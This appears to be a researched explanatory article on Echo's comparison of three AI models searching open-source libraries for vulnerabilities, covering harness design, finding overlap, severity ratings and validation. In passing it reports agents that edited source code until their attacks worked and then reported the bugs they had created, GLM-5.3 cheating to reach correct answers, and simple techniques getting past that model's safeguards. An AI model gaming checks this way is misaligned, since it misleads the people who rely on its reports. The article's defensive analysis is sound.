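# How Far Leading AI Models Agree When They Hunt for Software Vulnerabilities

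## How AI models search code for vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to do harm, such as leaking data or crashing a program. Security researchers have long looked for vulnerabilities by reading source code and running automatic tools. Static analysers compare code with known bad patterns, and fuzzers feed a program large amounts of odd input until something breaks. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now do much of the human reader's work. They can read the code, identify possible flaws, and run the program to test for them.

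Models do much of this searching in open-source software, which anyone can read and which companies build into their own products. A flaw in one small library can affect many systems, and attackers can search the same code as defenders, sometimes with the same models. It therefore matters whether different models find the same flaws. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, described a comparison by the security company Echo in which three leading models agreed on only one of 121 potential flaws. Interpreting that result requires knowing what happens between the time a model first flags a possible flaw and the release of a fix.

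### One flaw, from suspicion to fix

In an invented example, web services use a small open-source library to unpack compressed archives that customers upload. The name of a file in an archive can include a path, and ".." in a path means the parent folder. If an attacker names a file "../../config/users.txt", a program that doesn't check names can write it outside the upload folder and overwrite the service's own list of users. The library's main unpacking function rejects such names. Two years later, a contributor adds a second function for archives too large to hold in memory and creates a vulnerability by forgetting the check.

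A security team that wants a model to find vulnerabilities needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it code, tools, instructions and a sequence of steps. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes the one that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built for its own code. In the first stage, reconnaissance, three agents, each a model with a task and some tools, read through the project and write down how its parts fit together and where an attack might enter. The harness then splits the search into small jobs for hunting agents, each of which tries one class of attack. About ten classes are built in, including injection and memory corruption, and the reconnaissance agents add others to suit the project. Cloudflare keeps each agent's material below a quarter of what the model can hold at once, because once that space fills up, the model starts to make things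 up and loses track of bugs it found an hour earlier.

For the archive library, one job might be to look for file names that lead outside the target folder. The agent finds a check for such names in the main function, then looks for other code that writes files. It finds no check in the function for large archives, so it hypothesizes that an attacker could use ".." in a file name to write files anywhere. To test this, it builds such an archive, unpacks it and looks for a file outside the target folder. Cloudflare's hunters test their ideas this way in a sealed-off environment, and the company saw its biggest jump in quality when it gave them that environment.

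What an agent finds depends a good deal on chance and on the model's tendencies. The agent would have missed the flaw if it had stopped at the check in the main function. Models also differ in how often they follow side leads. In Cloudflare's harness, an agent that finds something interesting outside its task can start a sibling agent to pursue it. The share of tasks that begin this way ranges from almost none to about a fifth, depending on the model. Two models can therefore get identical instructions and still read different code.

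The agent now reports a finding, which is a claim by a model or scanner that a piece of code may contain a vulnerability, whether or not it does. *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, explains that Claude Security, a code-scanning product from the AI company Anthropic, gives the type of flaw according to CWE (a public catalogue of software weaknesses), a level of confidence, a severity and a suggested patch. Severity rates how much damage the vulnerability could do, as Low, Medium, High or Critical. The agent in the example chooses Critical, on the grounds that anyone who can overwrite any file can take over the server. Cloudflare also makes its agents state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses. Without that rule, agents report permitted actions as vulnerabilities, such as a user with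 write access to a database writing to it.

Meanwhile another agent, which started from the upload page, reports that a customer's archive can overwrite the service's settings. Both agents have found the same missing check. Adding it would fix both problems, so the two reports count as one distinct finding, meaning an issue that analysts count once after merging repeated reports of it. Cloudflare also asks whether a single fix would resolve several reports. It could not tell by comparing file names and text, so it had to assign agents to the question.

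How strictly a team merges findings also affects any later measure of agreement. Overlap is the share of distinct findings that at least two models, or at least two runs, reported. It comes out too low if the team counts two descriptions of one flaw separately, and too high if the team merges two neighbouring flaws into one.

The next step is validation, which checks whether a finding is real and how severe it is, either by review or with a proof of concept, a small working demonstration that triggers the vulnerability. Some findings are false positives, which flag safe code as vulnerable. Cloudflare has seen agents edit the source code until their attack worked and then report the bug they had created. Its harness therefore discards any finding without a proof of concept that runs against the original code. A separate agent, which cannot file findings of its own, then tries to disprove the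 remaining findings, and a different model reassesses those that it fails to disprove.

The archive finding passes validation because the test file lands outside the folder. The validator lowers its severity to Medium because few services handle archives large enough to need the second function, and most of those run under an account that can write to little besides the upload folder. Cloudflare can judge severity this way for its own systems because its agents can consult the company's configuration files and internal documents. A library's maintainers cannot see how each user has set it up, so two careful people may rate the same flaw differently even if both have read the code correctly. Once findings are rated, the team sorts them into those that need action, those that can wait and those to discard.

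The finders then tell the maintainers privately, because a public description would show attackers how to exploit the flaw while every user was still exposed. This practice is called coordinated or responsible disclosure, and it is why Echo has not named the projects it searched. Finders who want credit before the details are public can publish a cryptographic hash of them, as Anthropic did for many unfixed flaws in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of a programme to secure critical software. A hash reveals nothing about the text behind it, but once the text is published, anyone can confirm that the two match.

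The patch for the archive library adds one line, the check that the first function already had. The maintainers confirm that the attack worked before the change and fails after it, review the code and release a new version. Services that use the library remain vulnerable until they install that version. Models can write patches too, but Cloudflare requires a person to review each one, because a model left alone will fix a security bug and quietly break something else.

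OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the company used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained specially for security work, to examine V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model found two previously unknown flaws. The first was in V8's compiler, which skipped a safety check when it converted values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If a program then used this number to pick an item from a list, the compiler might wrongly treat the number as falling within the list and leave out the usual test. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory that belonged to other objects. The second flaw offered a way out of the sandbox that V8 keeps around such memory. OpenAI's researchers validated both flaws and reported them to Google. Google fixed the compiler flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-15903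 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

### Precision, recall and the missing list

Precision is the share of a model's findings that are real vulnerabilities. Recall is the share of the real vulnerabilities in the code that the model finds. Suppose a code base contains 20 vulnerabilities and a model reports 16 distinct findings, 12 of them real:

- precision = 12 / 16 = 75%
- recall = 12 / 20 = 60%

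The four false reports waste someone's time, and eight flaws remain in the code undetected. A more cautious model might report only six findings, all real, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 30%. Cloudflare instead tunes its hunters to report too much, reasoning that attackers can chain small weaknesses together. Later stages then have to filter out the excess.

Reviewers can measure precision by checking the 16 findings and counting the real flaws. To measure recall, they also need the total number of real flaws in the code, which is 20 in this invented example but unknown in real code. They would have seen the same 12 real flaws whether the code contained 12, 20 or 120, so they could not have told from the results whether recall was 100%, 60% or 10%.

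Cloudflare gives no figure for the bugs its system misses. It argues that any figure for recall, the share of real bugs found, is speculation because there is no list of every real bug in a code base. Instead, the company checks whether repeat runs still find new bugs. They do, so earlier runs must have missed some, but how many remain is unknown. Researchers can measure recall on test sets of known flaws, but the result applies only to flaws that someone has already found, which may well be easier to find.

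### The three models Echo tested

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, along with Claude Fable 5.1, which is for the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos would go only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. According to the technology site tbreak, Mythos and Fable are the same model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards. At launch only a set of US organisations could use Mythos, while Anthropic coordinated with the US government on wider access. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1.

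GPT-5.6 Sol is a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The company previewed it alongside two other models, Terra and Luna, before a wider release, and planned from the start to reserve the riskiest cyber capabilities for vetted organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In ordinary use, automatic filters screen requests about cyberattacks and sometimes block legitimate defensive work. To address this, OpenAI runs Daybreak, a programme for approved defenders. Its Blue tier, announced on 10 August 2026, removes those filters from Sol, and its Red tier gives access to specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. Echo used Sol through Daybreak, according to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), a copy of Echo's press release.

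Removing the filters made little difference to how often Sol completed requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. On an internal set of these requests, OpenAI found that Sol completed 1.5% with the filters and 2.0% without them, under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Sol was still a reasonable choice for Echo's purpose, which was to find flaws and describe them. It scored higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber on OpenAI's own test of vulnerability discovery and report writing. OpenAI attributed the difference to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter and less detailed reports.

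GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, without applying for access, but running the 753-billion-parameter model requires server hardware. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. They probably came out in August 2026 or soon after, since the company's download page, *GLM-5.3*, includes a benchmark result dated 14 August 2026.

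Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and changed only the later training. The model's cyber skills grew faster than the company expected. In Z.ai's own tests, reported in *GLM-5.3*, the model scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a benchmark for vulnerability discovery, against 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, the score rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3.

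The open weights also mean that Z.ai could not switch off copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. By contrast, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, worldwide in June 2026 after a US government order, according to tbreak.

By the time Echo published its results on 18 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer models. Anthropic announced its models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and vetted organisations can apply for the new Mythos through the same kind of verification programme. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early September with a warning about its skill at cyberattacks, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. On 5 November, OpenAI announced a security model for finding and validating vulnerabilities in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. It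 then released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. In early December these were still the two companies' newest models.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the score on a test named CVE Rediscovery rose from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 to 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. Gains like this could in time change how far models agree. Two models that each find 60% of the flaws in a code base may have only 20% of all the flaws in common, but two that each find 90% must have at least 80% in common. CVE Rediscovery cannot show whether the newer models come anywhere near such recall on flaws that nobody has yet recorded.

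## Echo's comparison of three models on three projects

Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three open-source projects and published the results in a press release on 18 November 2026. Smith (2026) then interviewed Yuval Saggie, a security researcher at Echo, for *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*. Saggie gave more details about the method and explained why two of the models missed a flaw that the third found.

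### Three libraries, nine runs

Echo ran each model once on each project, for nine runs in total. The models used the same harness and read the same version of the code, and Echo put all their findings through the same validation process. The disagreement therefore can't be explained by one model having better tools or a newer copy of the code. But the harness may still suit one model better than the other two if Echo tuned its instructions while working with that model. The release does not describe those instructions.

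Chance is harder to rule out as a cause of the disagreement. An agent's early choices about which files to open affect everything it sees afterwards, and Cloudflare keeps finding new bugs when it repeats its runs. If Echo had run Mythos twice, the two lists of bugs would probably have differed. Without a second run, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models.

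Two of the projects are Maven libraries and the third is an npm package. Programmers use Maven, mostly for Java, and npm, mostly for JavaScript, to add ready-made code to their own programs. Mitchell reports that one Maven library has more than 24,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to follow, and that the other has more than 80,000 lines of code. The npm package gets more than 350 million downloads a month.

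Saggie told Smith that Echo had picked "popular libraries whose whole job is to read data from strangers". Attackers like such code because they can attack it just by sending it data. It probably has more flaws that attackers can reach than, say, a library for drawing charts.

The choice of projects may also have lowered the overlap. Researchers have examined these libraries for years, and their active maintainers have probably fixed most of the obvious flaws. If the remaining flaws are hard to spot, each model will find only a small share of them, and seldom the same ones. A neglected project full of easy flaws might produce much more agreement. Echo does not claim that its exact numbers apply to languages or kinds of software it did not test.

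### From 446 findings to 121

The models first raised 446 findings. Echo cut these to 121 distinct ones by removing four kinds of report, which Mitchell lists:

- repeated reports of the same issue
- issues in code that an attacker cannot reach
- behaviour that the project's own documentation describes
- false positives

The filter removed 325 findings, or 73%. Repeated reports can be correct, so this is not a false-positive rate. Suppose three models file ten reports on a small library. Six describe the same two real flaws, which all three models found. Two concern a function that never receives outside data, one describes something the manual already warns about, and one is based on a misreading of the code. The filter would keep two findings and remove 80% of the reports, even though only one of the ten was wrong about the code.

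Echo has not published how many findings it removed for each reason, and its totals are consistent with very different splits. If the 446 include each model's reports separately, the surviving findings account for at least 143 of them: 100 for the findings that only one model made, 40 for the 20 that two models made, and three for the one that all three made. Most of the remaining 300 or so could be further repeats, since several agents in one run can report the same flaw. Or most could be false positives, which would make up around two thirds of the original 446.

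The filter also let some false positives through. Echo reports later proof-of-concept tests for only 55 of the 121 findings, those the models had rated High or Critical, and 13 of them did not work at all. The other 66 had only passed the filter as plausible, which is weaker evidence than a working exploit. Echo therefore calls the 121 findings "potential issues", and its overlap figures measure agreement on plausible findings. Agreement on confirmed vulnerabilities could be higher or lower.

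### How far the three lists overlapped

The figures in the first two columns below come from Echo's release, which IT Business Net reprinted. The third column counts a finding once for each model that made it.

| Models that made the finding | Distinct findings | Entries on the models' lists |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 20 | 40 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 121 | 143 |

The three models reported 121 distinct findings, and 21 of them (17%) appeared on more than one model's list. Agreement is somewhat higher when each model's findings are counted separately. The three lists had 143 entries in total, and 43 of those (30%) also appeared on at least one other list.

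The release does not give Echo's rules for merging reports, and small changes to them would matter. If Echo had missed ten matches, 20 of the findings credited to only one model would really be ten flaws that two models had described differently. Merging them would leave 111 distinct findings, 31 of them shared, and raise the overlap from 17% to 28%, which would still be low but much less striking.

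The order of the steps also matters. If Echo discarded weak reports before merging the rest, it may have thrown out one model's unclear description of a real flaw and kept another's clear one. It would then have credited the flaw to one model when two had found it.

Echo also had to decide what counts as finding a flaw. GLM-5.3 and Mythos both reported an issue in the npm package that GPT-5.6 Sol noticed but dismissed as documented behaviour. All three models found this issue only if noticing it is enough. Because just one finding is listed as shared by all three, one such decision could double the headline figure or reduce it to zero.

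Before filtering, all three models flagged the same eight issues, but only one survived. Echo does not explain why the other seven were removed, and some may have been the same flaw described differently. But most were probably false positives that all three models reported independently. Leading models learn from much of the same public code and security writing, so the same harmless pattern can plausibly mislead them all.

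Agreement among the models was a poor substitute for validation in this comparison. A team that kept only the issues on which all three models agreed would have kept eight, seven of which Echo's filter rejected, and discarded 120 of the 121 findings that passed.

The low overlap is probably not just due to one model being much weaker than the others. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, scored 83.8% on CyberGym in Z.ai's own tests, within a percentage point of both GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. With scores this high, all three must have solved at least 52% of the tasks in common. However, CyberGym gives every model the same tasks, while in Echo's test the models had to decide where to look and what to look for.

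### A flaw that only Mythos reported

One flaw in the npm package shows how such decisions can lead the models to different results. Services use the package to handle archives, and a very small piece of malformed data can crash a service that is adding files to one. The package already detects this kind of data and almost everywhere treats it as a warning and continues, but in one place it raises an error that bypasses the application's error handling and ends the whole process.

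The affected services run on Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. One Node.js process often serves many users at once, so an attacker who can supply the bad data may be able to cut them all off. This would cause an outage but would not give the attacker any data.

The code in that one place may look harmless by itself. To see the flaw, a reader has to know how the rest of the library treats the same data or work out what happens to the error after the library raises it. Mythos reported the flaw. Saggie told Smith that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code. GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for a different kind of attack.

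These two misses call for different remedies. A harness could address the first by recording which files the agents have opened and sending new agents to the rest. It could address the second by sending another agent, perhaps using the same model, through the same file to look for a different class of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol might well have reported the flaw if it had been told to look for ways to crash the service. Adding a second model is therefore only one way to fill such gaps.

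One run also can't show whether GLM-5.3 tends to skip code of this kind or just happened to skip it that time. SRLabs' *beyond fable* provides some evidence of lasting differences between models. The security consultancy compared Claude, GLM-5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 on two code bases, and together the models found 53 categories of vulnerability. Claude was best at reasoning about how a system fits together, GLM-5 at tracing data through a program, and Gemma 4 at spotting suspicious patterns line by line in small sets of files. Qwen3.6 stood out for its broad coverage.

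SRLabs concluded that a second model adds coverage even when it is much smaller than the first. This is plausible, and Cloudflare also found that different models each find a different share of the bugs in the same target. However, a second run of the same model usually adds coverage too, so the case for using several models depends on whether they add more than repeat runs at the same cost.

### Which model led, and at what cost

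Mythos had the most validated findings across the three projects, although GPT-5.6 Sol had the most on one of them. GLM-5.3 also found some real issues that the other two missed. The release does not give totals for each model, so the size of Mythos's lead is unknown. Echo did one run per project, so if the lead is narrow, a repeat of the test could easily put another model first.

The costs differed far more clearly:

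| Model | Cost of its three runs | Average per project |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | about $22 | about $7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $30 | $10 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | about $303 | $101 |

In its release, Echo presents these figures as evidence that more expensive AI does not guarantee better coverage. This is true in the weak sense that the cheapest model found things the most expensive one missed, but the most expensive model came first overall. The figures do not show whether the most expensive model's lead was worth ten times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, since that depends on the missing totals.

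A comparison at equal cost would have been more useful to a team with a fixed budget. For the price of the three Mythos runs, Echo could have run GLM-5.3 on all three projects 13 times. Those 13 passes might have found most of what Mythos found, or GLM-5.3 might have kept returning to the same places and never opened the faulty archive code. A team that has already paid for Mythos could add the other two models for $52, or 17% more, and they did produce findings that Mythos lacked.

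Searching for vulnerabilities cost about $355 across all nine runs, or roughly $3 per distinct finding, not including the cost of checking the findings. A day of a security engineer's time can easily cost more than all nine runs, so the cheapest search may cost more overall if it leaves people with more to check. According to Echo, GLM-5.3 was the least reliable of the three models at judging what an attacker could actually exploit, so a defender using it would have to budget for more validation.

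### What Echo sells

Echo has a commercial interest in the result. Its products include code libraries, operating-system packages and container images (ready-made packages of software that companies run on their servers), and it advertises the container images as free of vulnerabilities. On 14 October 2026, five weeks before it published the comparison, it also launched Echo Frontier, a service that runs several leading models to hunt for unknown vulnerabilities (Echo, 2026).

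*Echo launches Frontier to patch AI-found zero-days* (Sugue, 2026) describes how Frontier handles zero-days, which are flaws that attackers could exploit before an official fix exists. Models and human researchers find a possible flaw, and Echo checks it against a working exploit. Echo then tells the maintainers, writes and tests its own patch, and adapts the patch for older versions where customers need them. Customers receive the patched software privately, through the systems their programmers already use to fetch packages. When the maintainers release an official fix, Echo moves its customers to it.

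In one case, Echo confirmed a high-severity flaw in OpenEXR, a library for image files, that an attacker could use to make software crash or stop responding. Echo gave its customers a patch in about two days, roughly two months before the official fix. This benefits customers, but it also means that Echo earns money from the period when few people know about a flaw and only its customers have a patch.

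The comparison supports nearly every part of this offer. Customers need several models if each finds different flaws, someone to validate the findings if many are wrong or exaggerated, and private patches if maintainers take months. The release ends with Frontier, which it says Echo built "with that in mind".

None of this shows that the numbers are wrong. Echo gave Smith some inconvenient details, including that GLM-5.3, one of the models tested, wrote the proofs of concept for all the models' findings. But Echo had good reason to prefer a low overlap, and it alone set the rules for merging reports and chose the headline figure. "One in 121" sounds more alarming than "30% of each model's entries, on average, appeared on another list", though both describe the same data.

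The release is also selective about GLM-5.3. To show that attackers could do serious harm with a model anyone can download, it notes that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. The figures support this, with GLM-5.3 producing working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview is an older model than the one Echo tested. In Z.ai's own ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, far behind Mythos 5 at 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.5%.

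Comparisons by organisations with nothing to sell would help. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) asked three models to assess the code of one piece of software and compared their results. It used only public versions of the models, with the usual safety controls, so its test does not directly check Echo's results with Mythos 5.1 and the Daybreak version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outsiders can check Echo's work more closely once the maintainers have released fixes and Echo has named the projects. Anyone with access to the models could then repeat the search on the same version of the code, and the maintainers' patches would show which findings they had accepted. A CVE number would be weaker evidence, because Echo is one of the organisations authorised to assign them.

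## How many of Echo's severe findings held up

Echo's own test is the best evidence on whether the models' findings are real until outsiders can repeat its search. The models rated 55 of the 121 distinct findings High or Critical, and Echo tried to exploit all 55. Just over half of these attempts did the kind of damage that the models had claimed.

### How raters score severity

Most security teams rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. In version 3.1, which is still in wide use, the rater answers eight questions. Four concern the difficulty of the attack: whether the attacker can launch it over the internet, whether it depends on conditions outside their control, whether they need an account, and whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file. Three more concern how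 much the attack harms the secrecy of data, its integrity, and the availability of the service. The last is whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component. A formula turns the answers into a score of up to 10. Scores below 4.0 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical.

A rater who changes one or two answers can change a flaw's severity score substantially. The scores below are for a flaw that anyone can attack over the internet, without an account or help from a victim.

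| What the attacker can do | CVSS 3.1 score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the server | 9.8 | Critical |
| Crash the service and keep it down | 7.5 | High |
| Interrupt the service briefly | 5.3 | Medium |
| Interrupt the service briefly, and only with lucky timing | 3.7 | Low |

A severe rating holds only if the attacker's data reaches the faulty line, no earlier check stops it, and the failure does as much harm as the model expects. Running an attack tests all three conditions at once, but a model that only reads the code has to judge each one. If it judges each correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 51% of the time.

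Flaws in libraries are especially hard to rate because the harm depends on how each service uses the library, as with the invented archive library. Under the CVSS guidance, raters should assume a reasonable worst case, but they can disagree about what is reasonable.

Echo's four labels match those of CVSS, but neither its release nor the articles by Smith and Mitchell name the standard it used. If the models chose labels without calculating scores, some of their disagreement may have been about what the labels mean.

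### What happened to the 55

Echo put the 55 findings through automated proof-of-concept testing. Saggie gave Smith the results:

| Result | Findings | Share of the 55 | Share of the 121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still High or Critical | 31 | 56% | 26% |
| Worked, but did less damage than claimed | 11 | 20% | 9% |
| Did not work | 13 | 24% | 11% |
| Not tested, because rated below High | 66 | – | 55% |

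The press release gives the figure of 26%, while Saggie called 56% "the fairer measure". The 56% measures how far a team can trust a severe rating, since testing confirmed slightly more than half of the flaws that these models called High or Critical. The 26% covers the whole filtered list, where a team can expect about one confirmed severe flaw in every four entries. It is misleading as an error rate because more than half of the findings on that list were never rated severe.

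The 26% figure is a minimum even for the whole list, because models can underrate flaws as well as overrate them, and Echo's test could detect only the overrated ones. Attackers can also chain small flaws to do more harm than the flaws would do separately.

The release presents these numbers under the claim that "Most AI-generated findings didn't hold up", but they do not support it. Of the 121 findings, 31 held up, 24 fell short and 66 were not tested. Of the 55 that were tested, 42 (76%) worked to some extent. If the other 66 failed at the same rate, about 16 of them would not work at all, but the actual rate could easily be higher or lower.

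With only 55 findings, the 56% figure is compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 69%, and the real uncertainty is larger because all the findings come from three projects. The figure also pools the results of three models. GLM-5.3 was the least reliable at judging what attackers could exploit, so the other two together probably did better than 56%.

Smith and Mitchell both report that testing confirmed the 31 findings at High severity. If this is exact, testing confirmed none of them as Critical, and Echo counted any that dropped from Critical to High as having held up. The published figures don't include how many of the 55 the models had rated Critical, so a team can't tell how often that rating was right. Critical reports are the ones most likely to pull engineers off other work.

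### One npm issue, four ratings

The widest disagreement in the release is over an issue in the npm package, separate from the crash that only Mythos reported. GLM-5.3 rated the issue Critical, Mythos rated it High, and GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it because the documentation describes it. Echo's validation then rated it Low.

The release does not describe the issue, but an invented example shows how models can read the same code correctly and still disagree this much. Suppose the package has an option that runs a program of the caller's choice on each file before adding it to an archive. The first model assumes that any visitor to a website could set this option and run programs on the server, so it rates the issue Critical, with a CVSS score of 9.8. The second assumes that the attacker would need an account, which lowers the score to 8.8, or High. The third finds the option in the manual and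 concludes that it works as intended.

A tester then builds a small service around the package. The attack works, but only when the tester sets the option in the service's own code, which an outsider could not normally do. The tester rates the issue Low. All three models were right about what the option does, but they disagreed about who could set it. That can't be determined from the package's code.

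The real npm issue was presumably one of the 11 that worked but did less damage than claimed. A majority vote would have rated it far too high, since two of the three models called it severe. The maintainers might then have rushed out an emergency release for something that could have waited. GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to the final rating, but dismissing behaviour because it is documented risks missing real problems. Documented behaviour can still be dangerous, and if a model dismisses it, nobody gets a report to validate.

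### A tested model wrote the attacks

GLM-5.3 wrote the proofs of concept for every model's findings, including its own. When Smith raised this, Saggie pointed out that Echo had used one model to grade all the models.

Using one grader makes the results easier to compare. If each model had tested its own findings, the best exploit writer would have confirmed the most, even if all three lists were equally good. But the grader, GLM-5.3, may have found its own findings easier to confirm, because it had already worked out how an attack might use them. For a flaw that only Mythos found, it had to follow Mythos's reasoning about code that it might never have opened. If it failed more often on those flaws, the test understated how well Mythos did.

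A model might also overrate its own work. In *The Ed-o-meter* (Yau, 2026), a comparison of 17 models on everyday tasks, Claude Fable 5 gave its own answers an average of 9.3 out of 10, against 8.6 to 8.7 for those of the models it judged independently. This is weak evidence of bias, since its answers may have been better. GLM-5.3 also had less room for favouritism in Echo's test, because it had to produce a working attack, not just an opinion.

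Echo's results give no sign that GLM-5.3 favoured its own findings when grading. Mythos had the most validated findings, and GLM-5.3 ranked worst at judging what attackers could exploit. Lenient grading of its own findings would have tended to produce the opposite.

Echo may have chosen GLM-5.3 because it was the cheapest of the three models and is less likely to refuse this kind of work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete exploits on its own and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2% of OpenAI's advanced attack requests even with the extra filters off, though it may complete requests for a simple proof of concept more often.

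### What a proof of concept can settle

A failed proof of concept shows that GLM-5.3 could not make the attack work with the time and tools it had. This will often be because the finding was wrong. But the test may have lacked a condition the attack needs, such as a particular version of Java, or a better exploit writer might have succeeded.

Some other models were better than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits. *GLM-5.3* gives Z.ai's own results on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks. With a two-hour budget, GLM-5.3 solved 105, Claude Fable 5 solved 181 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216. The gap probably mattered less in Echo's test, because the ExploitGym tasks include attacks on V8 and the Linux kernel, which are usually much harder than crashing a library with a bad file. Still, some of the 13 failures may be real flaws that GLM-5.3 could not exploit. If all 13 were real and severe, the models' severe ratings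 would have been right 80% of the time.

The same applies to the 11 findings that Echo downgraded. GLM-5.3 may have managed only to crash a program that a more skilled attacker could have taken over.

One remedy is to ask separately whether a flaw is real and whether an attacker can use it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system for finding flaws in the Linux kernel, with one stage that validates them and another that assesses whether they can be exploited. If Echo reported its results this way, readers could see how many of the 13 failures were misreadings of the code and how many were real flaws that GLM-5.3 could not exploit.

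An attack in Echo's test could also have succeeded through a neighbouring flaw and seemed to confirm a report that was wrong. *GLM-5.3* describes a benchmark paper that measured how many of each model's successes used the vulnerability the task's designers had intended. The share ranged from 36.4% to 83.1%, depending on the model, and the other successes used a different bug.

GLM-5.3 has also cheated to get correct answers and violated instructions, according to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). As noted earlier, Cloudflare caught agents editing source code until their attacks worked. How far to trust the 31 confirmed findings therefore depends on whether Echo ran each attack against an unmodified copy of the code and had someone read the exploits.

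Outside reviewers can avoid the conflict of interest. External security firms checked 1,900 possible flaws that Mythos Preview reported in open-source projects and found that 1,726 (91%) were real, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. This is well above the 76% of Echo's severe findings that worked, but the figures come from different models and projects, and a reviewer can accept a flaw as real without building an attack.

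### The missing overlap among the 31

Echo's release gives the overlap for all 121 findings but not for the 31 confirmed as severe. Neither Smith nor Mitchell reports the overlap for those 31, which is the most important missing figure. In IT Business Net's copy of the release, Saggie warns that a defender using one model might never see the flaw that an attacker is about to exploit with another. That danger is greatest for flaws that attackers can use to do serious harm, and Echo has confirmed only these 31 as such.

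Based on the published figures, this overlap could be anywhere from zero to 65%. Of the 121 findings, 21 came from more than one model. One of these was probably the disputed npm issue, which ended up rated Low, so at most 20 could be among the 31.

If the overlap were zero, only one model would have listed each confirmed severe flaw, and the case for using several models would be even stronger than Echo's headline suggests. If it were 65%, at least two models would have listed most of the severe flaws, and a company with one good model would have missed far less than "one in 121" implies.

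It is hard to guess which is closer. The overlap could be higher for severe flaws if they stand out more than minor ones, or lower if the severe flaws left in such well-studied libraries are the hardest to spot. Echo could settle this by publishing how many of the 31 appeared on one, two or all three lists, without naming any project.

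## What the overlap says about flaws nobody found

The overlap between the three lists also gives a clue to how many flaws all three models missed. The more often separate searches of the same code find the same flaws, the fewer undiscovered flaws probably remain. Biologists use this reasoning to estimate the size of animal populations, in a method called capture-recapture.

### Counting fish without draining the pond

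Suppose biologists catch 50 fish in a pond, mark them and put them back. Once the fish have mixed, the biologists catch 40 and find marks on 10 of them. A quarter of the second catch is marked, so the 50 marked fish probably make up about a quarter of the pond, which would then hold about 200. The formula is

N = n1 × n2 / m

where N is the estimated population, n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches, and m is the number of fish in both. If only two of the 40 fish had been marked, the estimate would have been 1,000.

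The formula assumes that no fish enter or leave the pond, that every fish is equally easy to catch, and that the first catch does not affect the second. The estimate leaves out any fish that never come near the net.

Software engineers began borrowing the idea in the 1970s. Mills proposed planting fake defects in a program and using the share that testers found to estimate how many real ones they had missed. But planted defects tend to be easier to find than real ones, so Basin compared the lists of two testers instead. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's first use in software inspections to 1992. In an inspection, several people read the same document separately and list its defects. Eick and colleagues, who introduced the method to inspections, had no document with a known number of defects, so they could only ask the inspectors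 whether the estimates seemed plausible.

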